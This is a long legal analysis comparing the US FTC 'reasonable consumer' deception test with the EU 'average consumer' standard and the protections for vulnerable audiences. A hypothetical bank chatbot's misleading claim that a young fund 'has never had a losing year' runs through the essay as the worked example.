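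A correction can also come too late. In *Resort Car Rental System v. FTC* (1975), a case about a company that called itself "Dollar-A-Day", the Ninth Circuit held that a seller breaks the law by using deception to make the first contact, even if the customer learns the truth before buying. A money-back guarantee is no defence either, since returning a large purchase takes time and money.

But a well-worded, well-placed qualification can keep a slogan from misleading. In *Beneficial Corp. v. FTC* (1976), a finance company advertised an "Instant Tax Refund" that was an ordinary loan. According to the summary in the Federal Reporter, customers testified that they had not understood it was an ordinary loan, and their testimony supported the finding that the advertising was misleading. Still, the court rejected the FTC's view that no added words could make the slogan acceptable.

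If the chatbot added in a second sentence that the Harbour Fund opened two years ago, its answer would probably no longer be misleading. A link to the fund's documents probably would not be enough, and customers would not learn the fund's age from a general warning that chatbots make mistakes.

### Why the seller's intent does not matter

A seller can deceive people without meaning to. In *FTC v. Algoma Lumber* (1934), the Supreme Court held that timber sellers were "not relieved by innocence of motive". Coxe had made a similar point about the toothbrushes, writing that the rival should stop voluntarily if its motive was honest, and that the court should make it stop if its motive was dishonest.

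The FTC also does not have to find anybody who believed the claim. Its main purpose in these cases is to prevent harm, and waiting for victims would defeat that purpose. An advertisement can be likely to mislead before anyone reads it. The *Brief for the Federal Trade Commission in Opposition* (1986) stresses that the agency looks at the risk of harm and does not have to prove that customers relied on a claim or changed their behaviour.

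Intent can still help prove a case. The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it, and that an implied claim is material if the seller meant to make it. These presumptions would not apply to a bank whose chatbot left out the Harbour Fund's age by chance, but the bank would still be liable if the answer was likely to mislead.

### Which claims are material

Under the FTC's test, a claim or omission is material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do, including how they use a product after buying it. A false belief about the colour of the bank's logo would not be material, because it would not matter to anybody choosing a fund. The FTC treats materiality and injury as "different names for the same concept", because people who would have chosen differently have been injured by definition.

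The FTC presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that companies would not pay to advertise things customers do not care about. It usually presumes the same for claims about health, safety, cost or how well a product works. It also presumes materiality if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need information the seller left out. Sellers can offer evidence against these presumptions. In a painkiller case described on FindLaw, the FTC relied on experts and consumer studies from both sides to find that an implied claim of superior effectiveness was material, and the D.C. Circuit agreed.

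The FTC does not ask whether consumers' preferences are sensible. If people prefer one kind of wood to another, a seller may not substitute the second kind, even if it is just as good. The reasonable consumer has to interpret claims reasonably but may want almost anything. The reasonable person of negligence law is much more idealized, because negligence law also judges people's priorities.

### A significant minority

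In a footnote that may contain the statement's most consequential sentence, the FTC wrote that a material practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". An interpretation can be reasonable even if most people, or the most sophisticated people, do not share it.

Without this rule, a company could deceive four customers in ten and defend itself by showing that the other six were not deceived. The 1983 statement sets no minimum share, and earlier cases had accepted as little as 9 percent, according to Preston and Richards. They quote two commissioners, Michael Pertschuk and Patricia Bailey, who thought that 20 or 25 percent would generally be enough under the traditional rule, and that a smaller share might be enough if people could suffer physical injury or lose a lot of money.

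Deception law follows some of the Hand formula's reasoning by requiring a smaller share of consumers to be misled when the stakes are higher, but it leaves out the cost of fixing the claim. A seller cannot defend a deceptive headline by arguing that an accurate one would sell less.

It is less clear whom to count. Kirchner excludes people who misunderstand a claim unreasonably, so a survey alone cannot settle the question. If 15% of people thought that Danish pastry came from Denmark, the FTC would have to decide whether the size of the group made the belief more reasonable. The words "insignificant and unrepresentative" suggest that numbers matter, while "unreasonably" suggests that some mistakes do not count, however common they are.

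### Did the new wording weaken the law?

Pertschuk and Bailey dissented from the 1983 statement and sent Congress their own analysis in February 1984, defending the traditional standard. Under that standard, a claim was deceptive if it had a "tendency and capacity" to mislead. The new majority called this wording circular, which is fair, since it defines deceptive claims as those with the capacity to deceive. But "reasonable" can be circular too, as critics of negligence law complain.

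The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Southwest Sunsites, Inc. v. F.T.C* (1986) lent support to the criticism that the new test protected fewer people. The court found that every part of the new test made the FTC's task harder. The agency now had to show that deception was probable rather than just possible, and it had to consider reasonable consumers rather than any consumers. It also had to show that the deception was likely to injure someone who reasonably relied on it, whereas before it only had to show that a consumer might have thought the information important.

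The FTC replied that nothing fundamental had changed. Its brief in the same case described the statement as a synthesis of earlier decisions and quoted *Cliffdale*, in which the commissioners wrote that most earlier cases already used these elements. The agency had a strong interest in saying so, because the companies in *Southwest Sunsites* complained that it had changed the test after their trial, and it could have lost if the change had deprived them of a defence.

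The facts suggest that the wording made less difference than either side claimed. The companies had bought desert in west Texas for about $27 an acre and sold it for $600 to $700 an acre as a good, safe investment, although there was almost no resale market. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint under the older, broader test. The commissioners then found deception under the newer, narrower one, mainly because they thought the judge had misunderstood the allegations. The Ninth Circuit upheld their decision, reasoning that anything deceptive under the new test would have been deceptive under the old one.

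The critics were right that a test limited to reasonable consumers cannot protect more people than one that covers everybody. But Kirchner had already excluded some unreasonable readers 20 years earlier, and the reasonable consumer under the 1983 test still skims advertisements and may belong to a minority. Some courts continue to use the older language. In 2009 Washington's Supreme Court quoted both the Ninth Circuit's version of the new test and an older rule that the FTC should not judge a claim by its most sophisticated readers. The change is most likely to hurt credulous people whom a seller fools without targeting, because the FTC would judge their mistakes by the general public's standard.

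### Claims without evidence

The FTC can show that a takeaway is false only if it knows the truth, and sometimes nobody does. If a company says that its untested pill relieves back pain within an hour, the FTC might need years of trials to prove the company wrong.

The substantiation doctrine avoids this problem. The FTC reasons that someone who makes an objective claim implies that they have grounds for it. If they have none, consumers have a false belief about the evidence, whether or not the pill works. The FTC can therefore act by showing that the company had no reasonable basis for the claim when it made it.

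How much evidence an advertiser needs depends partly on the claim. Arnold & Porter's *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation* (2011) quotes the FTC's policy that an advertiser must have "the amount and type of substantiation the ad actually communicates to consumers". An advertiser that mentions two clinical trials must therefore have two. For health and safety claims, the FTC generally requires competent and reliable scientific evidence.

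*Cliffdale* shows why the timing matters. The company began advertising the Ball-Matic, a valve that supposedly saved fuel, in April 1979. It relied on tests by ordinary drivers, its employees' experience and information from the manufacturer. It already knew that a consumer magazine had found no significant savings from such devices. It also knew that a government test of the valve had been unfavourable, though the manufacturer had told it the test was unfair. It did not hire a scientist until late May. The scientist warned that customers' testimonials were not a scientific basis for the claims and recommended laboratory tests.

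The administrative judge at the FTC asked whether the company had relied on evidence that would satisfy a "reasonable prudent businessman". The judge found that the company had no reasonable basis for its claims when the first advertisements appeared, and its later research did not change this. Nor could it shift the blame to the manufacturer that had supplied the information and approved the advertisements. The prudent businessman standard, like the prudent man standard in *Vaughan v. Menlove*, applies to the conduct of the person acting, so the substantiation doctrine adds a standard of care to a test that is otherwise about the audience.

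One drawback is that the doctrine can punish a company for a claim that turns out to be true. If later trials showed that the pill worked, the original advertisement would still have misled people about what the company knew. The FTC could therefore temporarily keep useful information from the public, but without the doctrine, companies could run untested claims until somebody else paid to disprove them.

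The Harbour Fund answer does not raise this problem, because the bank knows when the fund opened. The problem would arise if the chatbot said that the fund was likely to hold its value in a recession. Nobody could prove that claim false today, but the bank would need evidence for it before the chatbot made it. This requirement is awkward for a company whose chatbot constantly composes new claims, because the company may not know in advance which ones it has to support.

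### Private lawsuits over product labels

The FTC often relies on its own reading of an advertisement. Preston and Richards cite a study of 3,337 FTC cases from 1916 to 1973, 87.2% of which had no tangible evidence of deception other than the advertisements themselves. Courts have generally accepted this practice. In *Resort Car Rental*, the judges wrote that the FTC has the expertise to decide whether an advertisement can mislead, and that consumer testimony is sometimes helpful but not essential.

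Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they can sue under state laws, some of which borrow its test. In these lawsuits, a judge's own reading often helps the seller. The seller can ask the judge to dismiss the case before there is a jury or much evidence, on the ground that no reasonable consumer would believe what the plaintiff claims to have believed.

In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), a man sued over shampoo and conditioner labelled "Nature Fusion", with a picture of an avocado on a leaf. He said the label had led him to think the products were natural, although they contained synthetic ingredients. The Ninth Circuit found the phrase ambiguous and held that a reasonable consumer who wanted to know what it meant could read the ingredients on the back. His complaint included a consumer survey, but the court gave it little weight because the participants had not seen the back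 label. The court upheld the dismissal of his suit.

Ambiguity helped the seller in this case. Under the 1983 statement, however, a seller is liable if one of two reasonable meanings is false. The FTC would still have had to decide that it was reasonable to read "Nature Fusion" as meaning that the products were natural. But it could not have dismissed that reading merely because the label also had an innocent one.

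Judges have some reason to be strict, because a lawyer can find a misleading interpretation of almost any label and sue on behalf of thousands of buyers. Early dismissal spares companies the cost of defending weak cases. But researchers could find out whether shoppers turn the bottle round by watching them in a shop. A judge who decides the question without such evidence may again be assuming that shoppers behave as she does.

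### Does the Harbour Fund answer deceive?

Federal law exempts banks from FTC enforcement, but banking regulators enforce the same prohibition on deception. Suppose one of them applies the 1983 test to the chatbot's statement that the Harbour Fund "has never had a losing year".

The regulator would not have to show that the sentence is false. A claim that something has never happened suggests that it has had many chances to happen, and the answer omits that there have been only two. The customer asked whether the fund was safe, so they would naturally take the reply as evidence that it is. The bank could point out that the fund's documents give its opening date, and the FTC does consider whether missing information is available elsewhere. But a customer who asks the bank a question can reasonably expect the answer to include the most important facts.

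Under the significant minority rule, it is not a defence that 780 of the 1,000 readers did not conclude that the fund has a long record, though this might be the bank's best argument. The other 220 readers (22%) fall within the range that Pertschuk and Bailey thought was generally enough, and the large sums that investors may lose would justify accepting a smaller share. Of these 220, 138 are neither finance professionals nor aged 75 or over, so the bank could not easily dismiss the group as unrepresentative.

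The bank could still ask how many of the 220 were acting reasonably. If 60 of them had stopped reading after "never", excluding them would leave 160, or 16%, which is below the commissioners' usual range. But the FTC asks whether the interpretation is reasonable, and all 220 reached the same one. A regulator who accepted that interpretation would have little reason to examine how carefully each person read. The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness in the regulator's evidence.

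Materiality should be easier to prove, because the missing fact concerns the fund's performance and safety, and the bank should have known that customers would need it. The bank could try to show that people who learn the fund's age invest just as often. This argument might have some merit in the version of the example where only one customer in 4,000 invests wrongly, but the FTC has never said how many people's choices have to change.

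A regulator would therefore have a good case, even if adding the fund's age cost more than the losses it prevented. It could also require the bank to add the missing fact. The D.C. Circuit's *Thompson Medical Co., Inc. v. F.T.C* (1986) upheld a similar order requiring a painkiller's maker to disclose in all advertising and labelling that the product contained no aspirin.

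## The average consumer in European law

The American test protects a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so a regulator can act even if most people understand a claim correctly. In European law, judges consider how a single figure, the average consumer, would react. They usually work this out without counting how many consumers would react that way, although the test sounds as though only the majority matters.

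### Six-grain eggs

The standard description of the average consumer comes from a dispute about eggs. The German company Gut Springenheide sold packs labelled "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs", each with a slip of paper praising the feed's effect on the eggs. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the company said that six kinds of cereal made up 60% of the feed. Shoppers might have thought that the hens ate only those cereals. The food authority warned the company repeatedly, ordered it in 1989 to remove the description and the slip, and fined its director in 1990.

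In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), Germany's highest administrative court asked the CJEU whether the test for misleading statements depends on what actual consumers expect or on what an imagined consumer would expect. The CJEU chose the imagined consumer and held that national courts must consider the "presumed expectations" of an average consumer who is reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect. A court that finds a case particularly difficult may use a consumer poll or an expert's report as guidance.

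The CJEU assumed a fairly capable shopper partly because rules that protect less careful ones can keep out foreign goods whose packaging is lawful at home. German courts, for example, had often protected hasty readers, and could ban a claim that misled as few as 10% or 15% of the public. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace the average consumer to *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), a case about a French liqueur that was too weak to be sold in Germany. The CJEU preferred informing consumers to banning products.

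The CJEU took the same approach in *Mars* (1995), where the wrappers of some ice-cream bars advertised an extra 10% in a coloured band that covered more than a tenth of the wrapper. The court thought that reasonably circumspect consumers know that the size of a marking need not match the size of the increase. The average consumer test arose from the court's protection of traders against national bans, unlike the American phrase about the "ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous", which comes from a case where a court protected one trader from a copycat.

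### The directive of 2005

The European Parliament and Council wrote the average consumer into *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Its more specific rules on misleading practices cover false information, overall presentations that are likely to deceive the average consumer even if every fact in them is correct, and omissions of material information that the average consumer needs.

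A business can break these rules despite taking proper care. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency's brochure said certain hotels could be booked only through that agency on certain dates. The hotels had agreed to this in their contracts but broke the agreement. The CJEU held that a practice that meets the definition of misleading is unfair, without separate proof that the business was careless. The average consumer is therefore an imagined audience, like the reasonable consumer in American law.

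The figure now appears in other European laws, including the AI Act. But Schebesta and Purnhagen, in *Island or Ocean*, found that of the laws using the phrase, only the directive had produced significant case law.

### What the adjectives mean

A "reasonably well-informed" consumer knows what any consumer can reasonably be presumed to know, the CJEU explained in *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024), a case about insurance sold alongside loans. This does not include facts specific to the transaction, because the seller has to provide those if they are material. In *Wind Tre* (2018), for instance, phone companies sold SIM cards with voicemail and internet services already switched on, and customers had to pay for them unless they switched them off. The CJEU doubted that the average buyer would know this or be able to change the settings.

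"Observant" is mostly about what consumers notice, and "circumspect" about how cautious they are in drawing conclusions, though the CJEU does not separate the two sharply. People pay more attention to some purchases than to others, as the CJEU accepted in a trademark case about shoes. Sellers can also direct attention. In *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016), a television company advertised its monthly charge prominently and a further fee, payable every six months, much less prominently. The CJEU held that this kind of emphasis can mislead the average consumer about the total price.

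A dispute about a firming cream with "lifting" in its name was partly about how circumspect the average consumer is. German law might have treated the name as misleading if it suggested lasting effects. The CJEU left the decision to the German court, but thought the average consumer ought not to expect lasting effects from a cream. It added that the word might mean something different to German consumers for social, cultural or linguistic reasons. The directive now lists these factors as part of the test.

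The word "reasonably" limits how much the law can expect of consumers. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*, which advised the CJEU in *Compass Banca*, states that it does not mean "perfectly" or even "particularly". The standard also stays the same whoever complains, so a claim does not succeed merely because the customer was unusually gullible, or fail merely because the customer was an expert.

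### Judging without a survey

The directive's preamble states, "The average consumer test is not a statistical test." National courts and authorities must use their own judgement to determine how the average consumer would typically react, just as the reasonable person is not defined by how the average driver behaves. Even if 51% of shoppers believed something false about a product, a court could find that the average consumer would not believe it.

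In the egg case, a judge might start from the fact that shoppers know hens eat grain but do not know the recipe for their feed, and spend only a few seconds on a pack of eggs. Because "six-grain" mentions no other ingredient, they might assume that the six cereals make up nearly all the feed, when the actual share is 60%. The judge would also have to consider whether this belief could affect what they buy. A judge who buys eggs can answer these questions from everyday experience about as well as anyone. She may judge less well when she never buys the product or when its customers are unlike her.

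One reason to leave the decision to the judge is that a survey can show how many people hold a false belief, but not how many are too many or whether they should have been more careful. The directive links the test to proportionality, which means that protecting consumers must not restrict trade more than the protection justifies. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a post on the blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law, argues that judges are deciding how much protection consumers should have, a choice they would still have to make even with a perfect model of how people behave.

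Courts should not let a survey dictate the verdict, but they have good reason to consider one. Under *Gut Springenheide*, courts may use polls as guidance, and the CJEU has left it to national courts to determine what percentage of misled consumers would justify a ban. A judge who relies only on her own experience may mistake her reaction for the typical one, as critics of the reasonable person test have long complained.

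### Would the consumer have decided differently?

Under the directive, a practice that creates a false belief is misleading only if it is also likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" that they would not have taken otherwise. This requirement is older than the directive. In the CJEU's *Verbraucherschutzverein eV and Sektkellerei G.C. Kessler GmbH und Co*, a case about the brand name of a sparkling wine, the name had to be likely to mislead consumers "and thus affect their economic behaviour".

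The judge compares two versions of the same consumer, one who encounters the practice and one who does not. If both would do the same thing, the practice is lawful under this rule, even if it gives the first a false belief. The rule is close to the American requirement that a claim be material. A likely effect is enough, so nobody has to show that a real customer changed their mind.

The requirement is also easier to meet than it sounds, because it covers decisions to keep a product, exercise a contractual right or do nothing, as well as decisions to buy. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a supermarket had advertised a laptop at a special price, but a customer who came for it could not find one in the shop. The CJEU held that the decision to enter a shop counts, since it is directly related to the decision to buy. By the same reasoning, a misleading online advertisement could break the rule by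 leading people to click on it, even if they learn the truth before they pay.

### The tea without raspberries

*Teekanne* (2015) concerned a German fruit tea sold as a "raspberry and vanilla adventure". The box showed raspberries and vanilla flowers and advertised natural ingredients, but the tea contained no raspberry, vanilla or flavouring made from either. The list of ingredients was correct. It included natural flavourings with a taste of raspberry and vanilla, and a careful reader might have understood that these were made from something else.

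In earlier cases, the CJEU had assumed that shoppers who care what is in a product will read the ingredients first, and a German appeal court had rejected the complaint against the company on this basis. But in *Teekanne* the CJEU held that packaging can mislead even if the ingredients list is correct and complete. Sellers may not use words and pictures to suggest that an ingredient is present if only the list shows that it is absent. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then found the packaging misleading.

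The case arose under food-labelling law rather than the directive, but the CJEU applied the same average-consumer test to the box. Shoppers who have just seen a picture of raspberries have little reason to check whether the tea contains any. In the American case about "Nature Fusion" shampoo, however, the Ninth Circuit expected an unsure customer to check the back of the bottle. One difference is that "Nature Fusion" was ambiguous, while the pictures on the tea box had a fairly definite meaning. Hinrichs and De Hert see *Teekanne* as a step towards a more realistic view of how consumers react.

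### Compass Banca

By 2024, the CJEU had accepted that the average consumer could be inattentive or confused, or lack technical knowledge. It had not said in general whether the average consumer also has the biases that psychologists find in real people, a question that *Compass Banca* raised directly.

Between January 2015 and July 2018, the Italian lender Compass Banca offered its borrowers insurance against events not necessarily linked to their loans, such as illness. Customers did not need the insurance to get a loan, but they received the two offers together and signed both contracts at the same time. The Italian competition authority thought this led people to believe they had to take both. It wanted seven days between the two signatures. The company refused, but offered to contact customers a week after they signed, ask whether they wanted to keep the policy, and pay the premium for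 that week. The authority rejected this offer, classed the practice as aggressive and fined the company 4.7 million euros.

On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the CJEU whether the average consumer was *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational decision-maker of economic theory. The Italian judges preferred to consider bounded rationality, the theory that people decide with limited information, attention and memory. They may choose differently when a seller presents the same options in a different way, which psychologists call a framing effect. For example, a borrower who sees a loan and an insurance policy side by side may assume they are a single package.

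The CJEU kept the old definition but held that it does not exclude cognitive biases, because a reasonably observant and circumspect person can have them too. However, not every risk of bias materially distorts behaviour. It must be duly established that, in the particular circumstances, the practice would affect such a person's consent strongly enough to materially distort their behaviour.

The judges then found that offering a loan with unrelated insurance is not automatically unfair, because it is not on the directive's complete list of practices that are. The offer is also not aggressive merely because it may create a framing effect, since an aggressive practice requires harassment, coercion or undue influence, and undue influence involves pressure. But the offer could be misleading if it made borrowers think that the loan depended on the insurance. Compass Banca said it had told customers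 that the products were separate, and the CJEU left the Italian court to decide whether the practice was unfair. If it was, the authority could impose a waiting period, but only if no less restrictive measure would work equally well.

Emiliou had reached similar conclusions through different reasoning. He thought that in some situations the average consumer could simply be a person with bounded rationality, for example when people tend to buy a product compulsively or under emotional stress. He argued that the directive would be unnecessary if consumers always acted rationally.

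The CJEU did not adopt Emiliou's description. It kept a single standard, the reasonable consumer, and asked whether a bias would affect that person. The difference could matter to a borrower who urgently needs money, because a judge following Emiliou might start by imagining someone who cannot weigh the documents calmly. Under the judgment, however, there must be proof that the joint offer would sway a reasonably careful borrower. Emiliou also thought that the way a seller presents an offer could itself exert undue influence, but the CJEU found that simultaneous offers alone do not put pressure on the consumer.

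The average consumer test is not statistical, so it fits awkwardly with the requirement to establish the effect of a bias. A judge can assume from her own experience that consumers read carefully, but a party who argues that a bias misled consumers may need evidence. The CJEU did not require an experiment or a survey. If national courts demand one in practice, though, that party will have a harder case to make than one who argues that consumers are careful.

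### Does the law expect too much care?

Critics have long complained that the average consumer is more careful than real people. Cohen (2019), in *Bringing Down the Average*, writes that most judges see this figure as resembling a perfectly rational actor. He cites research suggesting that people typically retain no more than a third of the information a seller discloses. Shoppers may judge how expensive a store is from the prices of three to five memorable items. Borrowers focus on a few prominent terms and underestimate what a loan will cost. Cohen thinks ignoring such limits does the most harm to groups such as poor, indebted and elderly people. He wants judges to assume that consumers are less sophisticated than both the businesses they deal with and the judges themselves.

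One defence of the average-consumer test is that traders need to be able to predict the law. A company can design a label for a moderately careful reader, but it cannot foresee every mistake a careless one might make. Another defence is that adults should take some responsibility for what they buy. *Consumer information in the case law of the European Court of Justice*, which gives a German view, rejects the picture of the buyer as a "helpless, debilitated, immature creature" whom advertising will mislead. On this view, consumers benefit more from information and a wide choice of goods than from bans.

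The argument from responsibility is strongest when a customer could easily have checked the facts and had some reason to do so. It is weaker when the seller's presentation removes that reason, as the pictures of raspberries on the tea did. Cohen's evidence concerns ordinary limits of memory and attention, so the law can protect people from practices that exploit these limits without treating them as helpless. But the evidence cannot show that any particular practice misleads a reasonable person, and the CJEU was right to require more than a general risk.

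Predictability depends on judges reaching similar conclusions, which is hardly certain when each uses her own judgement. Hinrichs and De Hert describe *Compass Banca* as a very cautious adaptation of the test, with a rather high threshold for proving that a bias makes a practice unfair. They expect national courts to interpret the ruling in different ways because the CJEU gave them little guidance. They also note that the court did not treat vulnerability as something everyone shares. Some scholars think this matters most online, where a business can identify a customer's weaknesses or even create them.

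Emiliou's account suggests that some of the criticism concerns how courts apply the test rather than how it is defined. He cites European Commission guidance that denies protection only to a "very credulous, naive or cursory consumer", which he calls quite a low threshold. A court that followed this guidance could accept most of Cohen's evidence without replacing the average consumer test. Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, was likewise reassured that the CJEU had mentioned only very credulous or naive consumers as falling outside the test.

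### National courts and the United Kingdom

Luzak also cautioned in January 2025 that the effect of *Compass Banca* would depend on how national courts applied it. In December 2025, Hinrichs and De Hert were still unsure whether courts in different countries would agree on what it takes to duly establish the effect of a bias. A planned Digital Fairness Act might give courts more guidance, but Hinrichs and De Hert were unsure how far the Commission would go while the EU was loosening its digital rules.

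The judgment came after the United Kingdom left the EU, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it. The UK had implemented the directive through regulations made in 2008, which the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced with similar rules in April 2025. The average consumer in British law is still reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, and a misleading practice usually still breaks the law only if it is likely to change a transactional decision. But a seller who invites customers to buy a product at a stated price can now break the law by omitting certain basic information, even if the omission would not affect anybody's decision.

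### Would the average consumer misunderstand the Harbour Fund answer?

If the bank and its customers are in an EU country, even one chatbot reply to one person may count as a commercial practice. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave a single customer the wrong date for the end of his subscription, and the CJEU held that this could be a misleading practice.

The average consumer presumably knows that investments can lose money, but would not be presumed to know when the Harbour Fund opened, because that fact is specific to the product. They would probably read an answer about their savings more attentively than the label on a pack of eggs. This helps the bank, since an attentive customer might ask how long the fund has existed. But the customer has asked whether the fund is safe, and "never" suggests a record long enough to judge that by. The fund's documents may give the opening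 date, just as the tea's ingredients list accurately described its flavourings, but in both cases the main message gives the customer little reason to look.

A regulator should not find the second requirement difficult to meet. A customer who believes that the fund has survived many years may invest, or go on to the application page without comparing other funds. As under the American test, the bank could reply with evidence that customers who know the fund's age behave the same way.

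The judge has to decide what a reasonably careful customer would conclude, not what most customers would conclude. The bank can argue that 780 of the 1,000 readers (78%) did not form the false belief, but that does not settle the case. The 780 may have avoided the mistake for reasons other than reading the answer carefully. Some might have known the fund already, and others might have skimmed the answer and formed no belief about the fund's record. The opposite result would not be decisive either. If 78% had taken the name "Harbour" as a guarantee against losses, a judge could still say that a circumspect person does not expect a guarantee from a name.

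The 22% who did form the belief support the regulator's case, especially because their interpretation is natural. An American regulator could count them as a significant minority, but a European judge would treat the figure as guidance about one imagined person, so two judges could accept the survey and still disagree. The regulator probably has the better case, because the answer leaves out the fact that would show how little "never" means. The regulator would not need to prove a cognitive bias, since even a careful person can draw the wrong conclusion when the bank withholds that fact. The bank may also face stricter rules in its own country, because the directive lets countries go beyond its requirements for financial services.

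## Children, older people and other vulnerable audiences

The Harbour Fund answer misled two in five readers aged 75 or over, 80 people in all, but a test based on the whole audience can overlook them. If the answer had misled nobody else, they would have been only 8% of the 1,000 readers, below even the 9% that the FTC once accepted as enough.

If a seller aims a message at a particular group, lawyers can judge it by imagining a reasonable or average member of that group instead of the general public. European law also protects vulnerable groups that the seller did not target but should have considered. Negligence law protects vulnerable people differently, by making a careless defendant pay for the harm the actual victim suffers, however fragile that victim is.

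### Messages aimed at a group

The FTC's rule for messages aimed at the terminally ill also covers children and older people. In *Ideal Toy* (1964), the FTC agreed that misleading claims "beamed at children" exploit people too young and inexperienced to suspect exaggeration. A six-year-old may believe a boast about a toy that an adult may treat as harmless puffery.

A group can be vulnerable because of what its members want, as well as because of age or illness. In a 1977 case about a weight-loss product, the FTC considered people who wanted to lose weight but regarded dieting as "bitter medicine", and so would find it hard to resist a promise of weight loss without dieting. The same people might be sceptical of claims about cars or mortgages.

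Judging a message by its target group can also help the seller. If a company advertises a prescription drug to doctors, the FTC takes their training into account, so the company may use a phrase that would confuse patients.

The FTC's 1983 statement is less clear about a seller that reaches a group without targeting it. Its summary covers a practice that "affects or is directed primarily to" a particular group, but the detailed discussion mentions only targeting. The difference matters for a bank's chatbot that anyone can use, because the chatbot may affect older people more than others even though the bank never targeted them.

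When a business directs a practice at a particular group, Article 5(2) of the European directive on unfair commercial practices requires the judge to consider its effect on an average member of that group instead of the average consumer.

### Groups the seller should have foreseen

Article 5(3) of the directive covers a "clearly identifiable group" whose members are particularly vulnerable to a practice or product because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The seller must have been able to foresee this, but need not have targeted the group. Suppose a company sends every household in a town an offer of a boiler warranty that looks like a final demand. Most people throw it away, but some people with dementia pay. The company could have predicted their reaction, so a judge may assess the letter by its likely effect on an average member of that group.

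Article 5(3) protects credulous people even though the average consumer test leaves very credulous people out, presumably because the article requires a group the seller could have identified in advance. A seller can plan for a group that it knows tends to believe a certain kind of promise, but not for one gullible person among thousands of ordinary customers.

*Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) calls the practical role of this article "extremely limited". The article only changes which consumer the judge imagines. It does not require sellers to give vulnerable people extra information, and sellers may generally aim advertising at them. Some scholars doubt that it applies to the directive's specific rules on misleading statements, which refer to the average consumer.

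### The Harbour Fund for the public and for pensioners

Suppose the bank offers the Harbour Fund in different places, and its chatbot always says the fund has never had a losing year. Suppose also that users in each place react as the matching readers did in the original example.

| Where the bank offers the fund | Readers | Believe the fund has a long record | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public website | 1,000 | 220 | 22% |
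| App for pensioners | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Service for finance professionals | 50 | 2 | 4% |

On the public website, nothing changes under the American test or the average consumer test. A European regulator might also invoke Article 5(3), since it lists age as a source of vulnerability and a bank knows that some of its customers are old. But the article applies to practices likely to distort the behaviour "only" of a vulnerable group, and 140 of the 220 people who formed the false belief are under 75.

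If a court took "only" literally, the bank would be better off if it had also misled younger people. A more sensible reading is that the article matters when a practice would not mislead the average consumer. The judge would first ask whether the average consumer would have understood the answer and, if so, consider older customers separately.

In the app for pensioners, the bank can no longer count the 800 younger readers as part of the audience. The 80 people's share of the audience therefore rises to 40%, which would give an American regulator a very strong case, apart from the missing control group.

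The European judge would imagine an average pensioner who uses the app. Most of the 200 pensioners did not form the false belief, so the bank could argue that the average pensioner would not either. But the judge might consider that many pensioners live on their savings and have dealt with the same bank for decades, which could make them more likely to assume that its fund is old too. She would need evidence for this, because otherwise she could replace the average consumer with a stereotype of old people. The average also obscures differences among the 200, who may include a retired fund manager, just as the average for all 1,000 readers obscured the differences between pensioners and other readers.

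The bank would probably win if it offered the fund only to professionals, even though the sentence would be the same. A developer testing a chatbot's answer therefore has to know where people will read it.

### Why a fragile victim affects only the damages

In the English case *Smith v. Leech Brain* (1962), a drop of molten metal burned a worker's lip because his employer had not protected him properly. The burn triggered a cancer he was already prone to, and he died three years later. The employer was liable for his death, although nobody would expect a small burn to kill a man. Lawyers often call this the eggshell-skull rule, after an imagined victim whose skull is so thin that a light blow breaks it.

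The rule applies only after a court has found the employer careless, and it stops the employer from arguing that a healthier man would have recovered in a week. To decide whether the employer was careless, the court asks what a reasonable employer would have done before the accident to prevent a burn. If the employer had provided a proper shield and the metal had still reached the worker, his family would have received nothing under this rule, however severe the consequences.

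One argument for the rule is that it makes careless people pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose careless drivers injure 100 people. Ninety-nine of them lose $1,000 each, and the last, who has brittle bones, loses $10,000, for a total of $109,000. If each driver paid only what a sturdy person would have lost, the drivers would pay $100,000 and the person with brittle bones would bear the other $9,000.

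A person's fragility can affect whether the defendant was at fault if the defendant knew about it. In *Paris v. Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a garage worker who was blind in one eye lost the sight of the other when a chip of metal flew into it. His employer knew he was blind in one eye but had not given him goggles. The House of Lords held that the employer had to consider how much worse an eye injury would be for the worker than for his colleagues, even if it did not have to give them goggles. In terms of the Hand formula, the probability of an accident was the same for everyone, but the loss was much larger for him.

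The eggshell-skull rule would therefore help little in deciding whether the Harbour Fund answer was misleading. The decision in *Paris* is more relevant, because a chatbot may learn a lot about the person it is talking to.

### Is everyone vulnerable online?

Article 5(3) treats vulnerability as a personal characteristic, such as old age or illness. Helberger and colleagues argue that this no longer makes sense online, where nearly all consumers are potentially vulnerable. They describe digital vulnerability as architectural (built into the design of websites and apps), relational (developed through a continuing relationship between seller and customer) and data-driven (dependent on what the seller's data reveal).

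Their main example is the persuasion profile, which estimates how well different methods of influence work on a particular person. One customer may buy when stock seems to be running out, and another when an expert recommends the product. A bank's system could learn that a customer trusts investments with a long record, and mention past performance whenever it talks to him. This can work even if he is not old, ill or gullible. The seller may even create a new weakness, for instance by getting him used to following the chatbot's suggestions.

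Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, add that manipulative designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on keeping users engaged. If they are right, such designs are unlikely to be limited to a few dishonest companies.

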